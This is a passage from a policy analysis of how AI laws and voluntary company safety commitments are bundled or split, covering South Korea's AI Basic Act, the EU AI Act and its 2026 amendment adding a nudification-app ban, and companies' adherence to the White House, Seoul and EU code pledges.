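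The Texas act's durability has also not been tested much so far. The legislature holds no regular session in even-numbered years, so its members have had little opportunity to revise the act.

### How South Korea merged 19 bills

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the largest successful merger among these cases. Members of the National Assembly first proposed such a law in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). After the 2024 election, a committee combined 19 bills from the governing and opposition parties into one text, which it approved unanimously in November. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in support, according to IAPP. The vote took place during a political crisis, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law.

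The act combines help for industry, such as research funding, data infrastructure and support for small companies, with transparency and safety duties for high-risk and generative AI. Both sides had filed bills, so both could claim credit for the result. Industry also got this help in return for accepting new rules.

The committees made agreement easier by postponing some disputes. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that members approved the text despite their differences, which they left to follow-up legislation. The penalties are also light, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect on 22 January 2026.

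The Korean act passed with 260 of 264 votes, which suggests that little in the final text was still contested. It is good evidence that legislators can combine many measures without losing support, but poor evidence that bundling can help pass a measure that would fail alone, because the act's measures to support industry and its modest transparency duties might well have passed as separate bills.

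The Assembly amended the act in December 2025, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the changes widened the national AI committee's mandate and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. At least in these respects, legislators expanded the package, whereas Colorado's legislators cut theirs back.

### Britain's bill was late before it was broad

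The UK's Labour government took office in July 2024 with plans for a fairly narrow AI bill that would have required companies to submit models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that ministers delayed it because they feared a backlash from the Trump administration. One source said that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

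In June 2025 ministers delayed legislation by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. The House of Commons had just rejected repeated attempts by members of the House of Lords to add copyright protections for artists and publishers to a separate data bill. The final data bill left the protections out but set a statutory timetable for further work on AI and copyright, as Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* explains.

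Adding copyright to the AI bill meant that the safety testing rules had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries. It could also have won the bill well-organised supporters, since many artists and publishers wanted a law. The bill was still narrow when it was first delayed, so bundling can't explain that delay. The government had a large majority in the House of Commons and could have introduced the testing rules separately. The simpler explanation is that ministers were reluctant to upset the US government and the AI companies.

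### Can rules against bundling keep measures apart?

According to CSG Midwest (2024), part of an association of state governments, 43 U.S. state constitutions contain some form of single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject. The rule is meant to prevent logrolling and hidden provisions. If a legislature breaks it, a court can strike down all or part of the law. In Canada, by contrast, the Speaker divides the vote while members can still change the result.

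Connecticut is one of the seven states without such a rule, so nothing in its constitution stopped legislators from combining measures on children's social media use, hiring software and job training in one act.

A single-subject rule would do little to separate agreed and contested AI measures in most states. Incident reporting and strict liability both concern AI safety, so a court could easily treat them as one subject. California has a single-subject rule, yet S.B. 1047 combined liability with a public computing cluster.

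Courts also disagree about what counts as a subject. Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, concludes that neither judges nor scholars have found a clear and consistent definition. In 2023 North Dakota's highest court struck down a budget bill for covering too many subjects, and legislators returned for a special session to pass its main contents again in separate bills. In 2024 Nebraska's highest court upheld a law that combined limits on abortion with limits on gender-affirming care. The political scientist David Schultz told CSG Midwest that Minnesota's rule had been "de facto dead" for a quarter of a century.

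Research gives little reason to expect that stricter enforcement of single-subject rules would help. Gilbert argues in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* that logrolling is not necessarily harmful and that riders are the greater threat. The two can look identical in a bill's text, so a judge would have to know how legislators valued each part to tell them apart.

Judges may instead rule according to their own politics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What’s Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), a post by scholars who had studied rulings on ballot initiatives, found that decisions applying the rule looked increasingly partisan. Initiatives go directly to voters, so the finding may not fully apply to ordinary bills, but it suggests that a sponsor can't easily predict whether a court would uphold a broad bill.

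Canada's procedure avoids some of this uncertainty because members know before they vote how the Speaker has divided the bill. C-27 also shows the procedure's limits, because both halves of the bill passed their separate votes and then waited in the same committee.

### The cases compared

These cases stand out because their outcomes differed so much, and they can't show how often broad bills pass. Legislators also watched each other, and Colorado's difficulties probably influenced the later bills in Texas and Connecticut.

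| Case | What the package joined | Who could block it | Result | Strongest other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, C-27 | Privacy law, privacy tribunal, AI act | Opposition majority in committee; government by delay | Died January 2025; privacy-only bill introduced June 2026 | Dispute over the tribunal, then the end of the session |
| Connecticut, 2024–25 | Duties on businesses, deepfake rules, training | Governor | Failed twice; deepfake and education measures passed in 2025 | Governor opposed the business duties themselves |
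| Connecticut, 2026 | Lighter AI duties, child safety, training | Governor | Became law | Governor helped write it |
| Colorado | Duty of care, impact assessments, disclosure | Governor; later, courts | Passed 2024; replaced 2026 without the first two | Federal and industry pressure |
| Texas | Bans on deliberate misuse, sandbox, advisory council | Either chamber; governor | Became law 2025 | Conservative state that favoured light rules anyway |
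| South Korea | Industry support, transparency and safety duties | National Assembly majority; president | In force January 2026 | Parties already agreed on most of it |
| United Kingdom | Model testing, later copyright | Ministers | Postponed repeatedly | Fear of upsetting the US and AI companies |

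## How did EU negotiators package the AI Act and its 2026 amendment?

EU negotiators settled the AI Act as a single package in December 2023, which probably gave binding rules for general-purpose models a better chance of passing than a separate law would have. In 2026 they attached a popular ban on AI "nudification" apps to a disputed delay of other parts of the Act. The delay seems to have had enough votes without the ban, so the ban probably gained more from the package than the delay did.

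### How the three institutions negotiate

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Most of them then need the approval of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and of the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments. Each adopts its own version of the text. Small teams from both then meet in private with the Commission, which helps them find a compromise. These meetings are called trilogues.

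The teams treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed. They may settle an article on the first day, but either side can reopen it until the whole text is finished. A negotiator can therefore offer a concession on police powers and withdraw it if the other side gives nothing in return. But a dispute over one chapter can hold up all the others.

Parliament then usually votes on the finished deal as a whole. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a right-wing group, tabled changes to the Act's amendment before the June 2026 vote. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that these changes never came to a vote because most members supported the compromise. A large majority can therefore protect a package from separate votes on its parts.

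In the Council, a law normally needs the support of 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. To block one, opponents need at least four governments representing more than 35%.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models (then called foundation models), which people can adapt to many tasks. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the arrival of ChatGPT turned a technical debate into a heated political one. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with binding duties for all foundation models. By October the negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered system that would put heavier duties on the most powerful models.

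In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to the proposed rules for foundation models. Their joint paper called for codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the three governments wanted the Act to focus on AI systems and their uses rather than the underlying models.

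France and Germany had a reasonable argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves, since the same model can draft emails or screen job applicants and only the second use is very risky. The usual reply is that a small company building a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect or repair that model, so rules on uses alone would put the burden on the wrong company. Both countries also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing their own models and had lobbied against the rules.

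Together the three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. But blocking it would also have meant losing the rest of the law, which governments had already endorsed in December 2022.

### What each side conceded in December 2023

The last round of talks began on 6 December and lasted 36 hours, a record according to Infosecurity Magazine (2023). If it had failed, the law would have been delayed into 2024 and perhaps past the European elections in June, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023).

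| Issue | Parliament's position | Governments' position | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Binding duties for all | Divided; France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct | Transparency duties for most, plus risk and security duties for the most powerful |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Full ban | Allow for listed purposes | Allowed for listed purposes |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in schools, in policing and at borders | No ban | Ban at work and in schools |
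| National security | Exempt military systems only | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum fine | €40 million or 7% of turnover | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |

The negotiators chose computing power as the criterion for which models would face the heavier duties. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* says they reportedly agreed on this after the first day, although the subject had seemed likely to complicate or even derail the law. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties but did better on the details. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

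Parliament's version had exempted open-source components but not foundation models. The deal also exempted open-source models, except the most powerful, from most of the transparency duties. This suited Mistral, which had released its first models openly.

Parliament gave up the most on police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that police may use live facial recognition only at limited times and places, and only to find victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent terrorism or look for people suspected of serious crimes. They may also search recorded footage for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes.

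Parliament got a longer list of banned practices, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. But civil liberties groups were unhappy. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights said the EU had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc", according to Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*. In the same article, the business group DigitalEurope complained that the late addition of foundation models had overturned the approach of regulating AI by its uses.

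Governments got the national security exemption they wanted. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* calls it a dangerous loophole because governments could exempt any activity they consider relevant to national security.

**Fines.** The euro figure is halfway between the two positions, and the percentage is Parliament's. The percentage matters far more for large companies, since the higher of the two amounts applies. The maximum in the table is for banned practices. Developers who break the rules on general-purpose models face at most €15 million or 3%.

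### Which trades are on record?

The best-documented exchange was in the talks on banned practices. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, written during the talks, reports that governments might accept more bans but wanted to concede as little as possible on security. The result fits this, since the ban on emotion recognition covers offices and schools but not police stations.

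The negotiators provisionally settled the binding rules on models in a first session of 22 hours and only then turned to biometrics. This order is consistent with a larger trade, in which Parliament accepted facial recognition by police in return for the model rules, but it does not show that one took place. If Parliament had walked out over policing at that point, it would have lost the model rules too. That risk could have helped governments even if nobody proposed a trade.

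The larger trade is possible but unproven, and there are simpler explanations. Many centre-right members of Parliament had wanted exceptions for the police all along, so the negotiators may not have had a majority willing to reject the Act for lack of a full ban. They were also exhausted and close to an election. If governments had wanted to trade the model rules for police powers, it would have been odd to agree to the rules first.

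The final votes don't show how much support the model rules had on their own. Ambassadors from all 27 countries endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and ministers adopted it on 21 May. France endorsed the text even though President Emmanuel Macron had criticised the deal within days of its conclusion. A government that disliked the model rules still had to accept or reject the whole Act, and by then it was isolated.

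### Would the model rules have survived as a separate law?

Timing is the best argument that a separate law on general-purpose models would have failed. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and it had never proposed one on these models. If negotiators had dropped the subject from the AI Act in December 2023, supporters would have had to wait for the new Commission that took office a year later. By November 2025, that Commission was proposing to loosen the Act. A separate law would also have given its opponents nothing they wanted, and France, Germany and Italy could have looked for a fourth government to help block it without endangering the rest of the Act.

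However, the model rules may have been more acceptable than the November paper suggests. Negotiators had nearly agreed on a tiered system before the paper appeared, and they settled the model rules before the dispute over policing. The final duties were fairly light for most developers, and the three governments never publicly found the fourth partner they needed. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* also notes that the 2026 amendment left the model rules untouched, although governments reopened much else.

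The timing argument seems stronger. A separate law might have passed eventually, especially after models became more capable, but probably years later. The rules' survival in 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping a law is easier than passing one. Companies had already started to comply, and opponents would have needed a majority to remove the rules.

The package also put the rest of the Act at risk. If France, Germany and Italy had held out and a fourth government had joined them, the bans and the rules for high-risk systems would have failed too. Supporters of binding model rules accepted that risk and succeeded, but they could easily have lost in an election year.

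### Why the Commission wanted a delay

The Act's most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, schools, critical infrastructure or border control. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would postpone the duties and reduce some paperwork.

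The case for delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for complying with the Act, and many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would check products. Companies could therefore have been breaking the law without official guidance on how to obey it. According to the draft text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' written comments, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

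The Commission first suggested linking the new start dates to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline. Parliament and governments preferred fixed dates, which companies could plan around. They chose 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

More than forty civil-society groups signed a letter against the Omnibus in April. According to The Next Web, they argued that talk of simplification hid cuts in the protection of fundamental rights, particularly for biometric identification and AI in schools. The delay means that a job applicant rejected by a faulty system in 2027 will have less protection than the Act originally provided. It also exempts more high-risk systems, because the Act mostly exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

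The concession on machinery was more than procedural, although The Next Web describes every concession in the package that way. Germany wanted to take machinery out of the Act's direct scope and leave it to existing product law. Parliament wanted to do the same for twelve laws, on products including medical devices and toys, but governments accepted only machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The Commission can write AI safety requirements into the machinery rules, with a deadline of August 2028. Until it does, nobody can say whether they will be as strict as the Act's. Köver (2026) describes the package more fairly in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, which reports both weaker obligations for industry and later dates.

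### How the nudification ban got into the text

The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. The idea for a ban came from a scandal that began in late December 2025, when xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature and users quickly began making sexual images of real women and girls. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that they made at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

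On 15 January, 57 members of Parliament from the centre-right to the far left called on the Commission to ban AI nudification apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Spain proposed a ban to the other governments the same month. Parliament's lead negotiators still left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

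In late February, governments commented on adding the ban to the Omnibus. Spain called the ban a "red line", and France offered its own wording. Ireland and Belgium supported the idea, though Belgium said it should not delay the Omnibus. Finland opposed new bans in this bill because they would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August, but its comment did not defend the apps.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council's talks, put the ban in the governments' final draft on 10 March, and Parliament's negotiators added it to their compromise on 11 March. The same day, the Commission confirmed that the existing Act did not ban these systems, which removed the main argument for leaving the law alone. Ambassadors endorsed the governments' version on 13 March. The governments still planned to let police generate synthetic abuse images to infiltrate paedophile networks, according to MLex's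 *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

Several politicians and institutions have since claimed credit for the ban. The Spanish government's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026) attributes it to Spain. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* attributes Parliament's version to a Green amendment. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, says in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* that he made sure the Omnibus covered the issue. All three claims may be true, since the Council and Parliament worked on separate texts. The competition for credit suggests that politicians expected the ban to be popular with voters.

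The final ban is narrower than Spain's draft, which covered fake images of people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts". The final version covers images of intimate body parts and sexually explicit activities, but not other private settings. It applies to systems built to make such images and to systems sold without reasonable safeguards against them. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens, said in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) that most AI companies already had such safeguards and would face minimal costs.

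### Did the ban win votes for the delay?

There is some evidence that including the ban helped. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that, after Parliament's committees approved their position by 101 votes to 9 in March, McNamara said he was glad they had found a compromise that was acceptable to the centrist parties and included the ban. This suggests that he thought the ban helped hold the compromise together. The Next Web reports that Parliament then treated the ban as a red line in its talks with governments.

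The Greens are the likeliest example of votes gained. They said there was no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the ban, and most of them voted for the deal on 16 June. The Left made the same two points and mostly voted against it. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the result by group:

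| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
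| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| **Total** | **423** | **57** | **174** |

The delay would have passed without these votes. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, so the Greens could all have voted against the deal without endangering it. Even if every centre-left, Green and Left member who voted for the deal had voted against it, it would have passed by 266 votes to 214. Most abstainers were on the right. The ECR abstained because it thought the deal did too little to simplify the rules, and some of its members might have supported the delay if the vote had looked close.

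This calculation takes the text as fixed, which is a weakness. Without the ban, centre-left negotiators might have asked for something else in March, such as a shorter delay. The centre-right could then have turned to the groups on its right, which would have pushed for more exemptions. The ban may therefore have changed the deal's contents even if a deal would have passed without it.

Support also fell between March and June, although the ban was in the text both times. In March, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June, 146 fewer members voted in favour and 151 more abstained. Parliament had lost eleven of the twelve product exemptions in the talks with governments, which probably explains much of the change on the right. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained,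 even though their government had asked for the ban.

The ban could have mattered more in the Council. The Next Web says France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the Omnibus unless it included the ban. Together they have about 46% of the EU's population, which is enough to block it. But Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* says only that France and Spain had pushed for the ban and that Germany and Slovakia supported it. France and Spain alone have about 26%, which is not enough. France's written comments also said only that it "could" be appropriate to ask for a ban.

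Any German threat to block the Omnibus would have been hard to believe, because Germany badly wanted the machinery exemption and blocking the bill would have meant losing it and letting the high-risk duties start in August. Spain's red line is on record, but Spain could not have blocked the bill by itself. The ban was probably an easy way to satisfy Spain and France, and there is little sign that the delay would have failed without it.

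### What the ban gained from the package

The ban would probably have passed on its own, but later. Soares calls it one of the most widely supported measures in the package. A separate law would have needed a new Commission proposal. The Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing the Act's list of banned practices and was still working on the review in March. The Omnibus took eight months to go from proposal to law, under heavy pressure to finish. At the same speed, a separate ban proposed in May 2026 would have become law in early 2027, and companies would then have needed time to adapt.

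The Omnibus was in effect a must-pass bill, because without it the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August. Unlike the attempts to attach preemption to US bills, this package added a popular measure, the ban, to a disputed bill. Nobody had a strong reason to remove the ban, so it stayed in with little trouble.

Finland's worry about timing was sensible but did not come true. Talks collapsed over AI in regulated products on 28 April, after about twelve hours. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. A serious dispute over the ban could have used up those six days.

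The EU could also have passed the delay separately. In 2025 it did this with its rules on company sustainability reports, postponing them in under two months while it continued to argue about their content. A separate delay for AI would have removed the August deadline from the talks on exemptions for machinery and other products, so opponents of the exemptions could have taken more time. But it would also have left the ban in a slower bill, so supporters of the ban had a reason to prefer the package even if they disliked the exemptions.

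The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but enforcement is patchy so far. Soares reports that in June only eight countries had designated an authority to supervise the market, and even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November 81 members of Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Slow preparation by national governments was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which depend on the same authorities as the ban.

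## Do companies sign and keep more when commitments are split up?

Splitting up a voluntary package can get a company to sign even if it dislikes part of the package. The clearest case is xAI, which signed only one of the three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There is much less evidence that companies keep more of their promises when they can choose each one separately. The promises they neglect tend to be costly, vague or hard for outsiders to check.

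### How a voluntary package differs from a bill

A legislature can pass a law over a minority's objections and bind everyone, but each company decides for itself whether to sign a voluntary pledge, and the others can go ahead without it. Organisers who want every large developer to sign therefore have to satisfy the most reluctant one. They can ask for more if they accept that some developers won't sign.

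Refusing to sign also attracts attention when the list of signatories is short and the companies are famous, so a company may sign a package even if it dislikes parts of it. It can then neglect those parts, especially if nobody checks.

A simple model shows how these pressures interact. Let s be what a company gains by signing, such as good publicity or easier dealings with regulators. For each measure, let c be the cost of keeping the promise and d the expected cost of neglecting it, which depends on the chance of getting caught. The company will bear whichever cost is smaller, so it signs a package of two measures if

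s > min(c₁, d₁) + min(c₂, d₂).

Suppose the package asks a company to publish a safety framework and to protect its model weights from theft:

| | Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of neglect without audits | Cost of neglect with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Protect model weights | 8 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose signing is worth 5 to the company. Without audits, its total cost is 3 (2 + 1), so it signs, publishes the framework and neglects security. With audits, the total rises to 10 (2 + 8), so it refuses the whole package. If it could sign the framework promise alone, and doing so was worth 3, it would sign with or without audits.

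Splitting commitments therefore matters most when someone enforces them. When enforcement is weak, a company can sign everything and choose later which parts to keep. The model leaves out companies that would protect their AI models anyway because they care about safety, and it treats each company's costs as independent of what its rivals do.

### The EU code, which companies could sign by chapter

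The voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models has three chapters. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of such models. The chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced ones.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. A week later, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025), it confirmed that companies could leave out whole chapters. A company that did so would still have to obey the law but could not use the omitted chapters to help prove compliance.

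Nearly every company that signed the code accepted all three chapters. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full code, including those five, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. It listed xAI for the safety chapter only. The list gives no reason for the drop in the total, though signatories may withdraw at any time.

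In July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta did not sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The option to sign by chapter probably gained xAI's signature on safety. xAI objected strongly to the other chapters and might well have refused an all-or-nothing code. But it might also have signed everything to avoid standing out alongside Meta as a company that refused. In that case, the option gained the EU nothing and lost it xAI's signature on the other two chapters. We can't observe what xAI would have done, and one company is a very small sample.

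Splitting the code into chapters did not persuade Meta to sign any of it. Meta announced its refusal the day after the Commission confirmed that companies could choose which chapters to sign. It objected to the code as a whole, so dividing it into chapters would not have resolved the complaint.

The 21 full signatures also overstate agreement about safety. Most of these companies probably don't develop models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so signing it requires little of them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies without such models may still sign the chapter, and should then name the less risky models they will apply it to.

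The code is an imperfect test of voluntary commitments in general because the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. A developer that doesn't sign must explain to the EU's AI Office how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, perhaps by comparing them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. xAI still has the transparency and copyright duties covered by the two chapters it left out, but it chose a less convenient way to prove that it meets them.

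The European Commission promised that, until fines became possible in August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. It is too early to tell whether xAI is following the one chapter it signed more closely than other companies are following all three.

xAI agreed with the safety measures but contested those on copyright. British ministers created a similar problem when they decided to settle copyright and model testing in one bill. But xAI had to accept or reject the safety chapter as a whole, so it could not, for example, accept the rules on risk assessment and refuse those on outside evaluation.

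### Packages that companies took whole

The Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, including safety testing, protection of model weights and labels for AI-generated content. Seven companies signed at first, eight more joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

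In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and the number later grew to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company can't keep its risks below the limits it has set.

The third package is the accord that President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

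| Package | Could companies sign only part? | Who signed | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No | 7 companies, later 16 | No monitoring or penalties |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | 16 companies, later 20 | Publicity |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, by chapter | 21 in full and xAI in part, as of September 2026 | The AI Act, with fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | No sign of it | 6 companies | Trump called it "morally binding" |

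Meta signed all three of the packages in this table that companies had to accept whole, but refused the EU code, the only one it could have signed in part. The most likely reason is that the EU code was backed by a regulator. This fits the model above, in which companies will sign almost anything if neglecting it has few consequences for them. Enforcement may not be the whole explanation, because the packages also differed in content and political setting, and Meta had its own disputes with the EU.

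Companies had opposed audit rules in California and New York, but a year after California's law passed, six of the most powerful people in the industry met at the White House and agreed to outside audits. Under their accord, however, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company faces no fine if it ignores the findings. The audits that companies accept in pledges may therefore be very different from those they oppose in bills.

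Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. At the same meeting, he backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies badly wanted that support, so it could have encouraged them to sign, but there is no evidence that Trump made it conditional on their signatures.

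### Did organisers loosen the wording to gain signatures?

The best-documented change in wording doesn't support the idea that companies sign and keep more when commitments are split up. In July 2023, the White House commitments covered models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the wording covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

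The September version was stricter for a company well behind OpenAI. It would have covered the company's next improved model, while the July version would have let the company release several new models without covering any of them, because none would have beaten GPT-4. The White House seems to have adapted the commitments so that they would affect smaller developers.

The texts contain plenty of loose language that makes signing easier. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before releasing a model, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They also set their own limits for intolerable risk. In the 2023 package, companies agreed to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", with no standard for how much they had to do. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms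 prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Negotiators may have chosen vague wording to bring in reluctant companies. They may also have been in a hurry, or unsure what to ask for in a new field. The final texts don't show which. Whatever the reason, vague wording has much the same effect as splitting a package, since each company can decide how much of a promise to accept.

### Which White House commitments did companies keep?

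Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 signatories had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if this material showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

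The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
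| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

(The last figure depends on Palantir. The study's text counts it among eleven companies with a score of zero, but its table gives it full marks.)

Protecting model weights is expensive, so its low score could mean that companies neglect costly promises. But secrecy also lowers the score, because a company with excellent security may not want to describe it and would then have scored zero. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues still think companies could disclose more, because at least one company had published evidence on each of the security questions.

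Rewards for reporting flaws are a better test of neglect, since companies have good reason to advertise them. If Wang and colleagues couldn't find a reward scheme, it probably didn't exist. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment even though such a scheme is cheap for a large company, so cost is only part of the explanation.

Whether a measure is controversial also explains little about which points companies earned. Nobody objects to helping citizens understand AI, yet no company earned the point for it. All 16 earned the point for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

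The score for labelling is high partly because eight of the companies didn't make audio or image models and got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Many of them follow a labelling standard that they helped to write through an industry group.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. The July group had slightly more time to meet the commitments, but both groups had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies were already doing more of what they committed to. If so, a high score doesn't show that signing changed anything.

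They recommend writing different commitments for companies with different roles, so that a company without its own models would not have to promise to guard model weights. This also splits up the package, but the organiser decides how. If companies decided, many would presumably leave out security. Tailored commitments would also make refusals easier to interpret, because a company could no longer say that a promise had nothing to do with its business.

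### What the Seoul signatories published

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They included all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and publishing one is not very expensive, so these eight must have expected little harm from breaking the promise.

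In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company might do more or less in practice. The criteria are also much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company broke 82% of its commitments.

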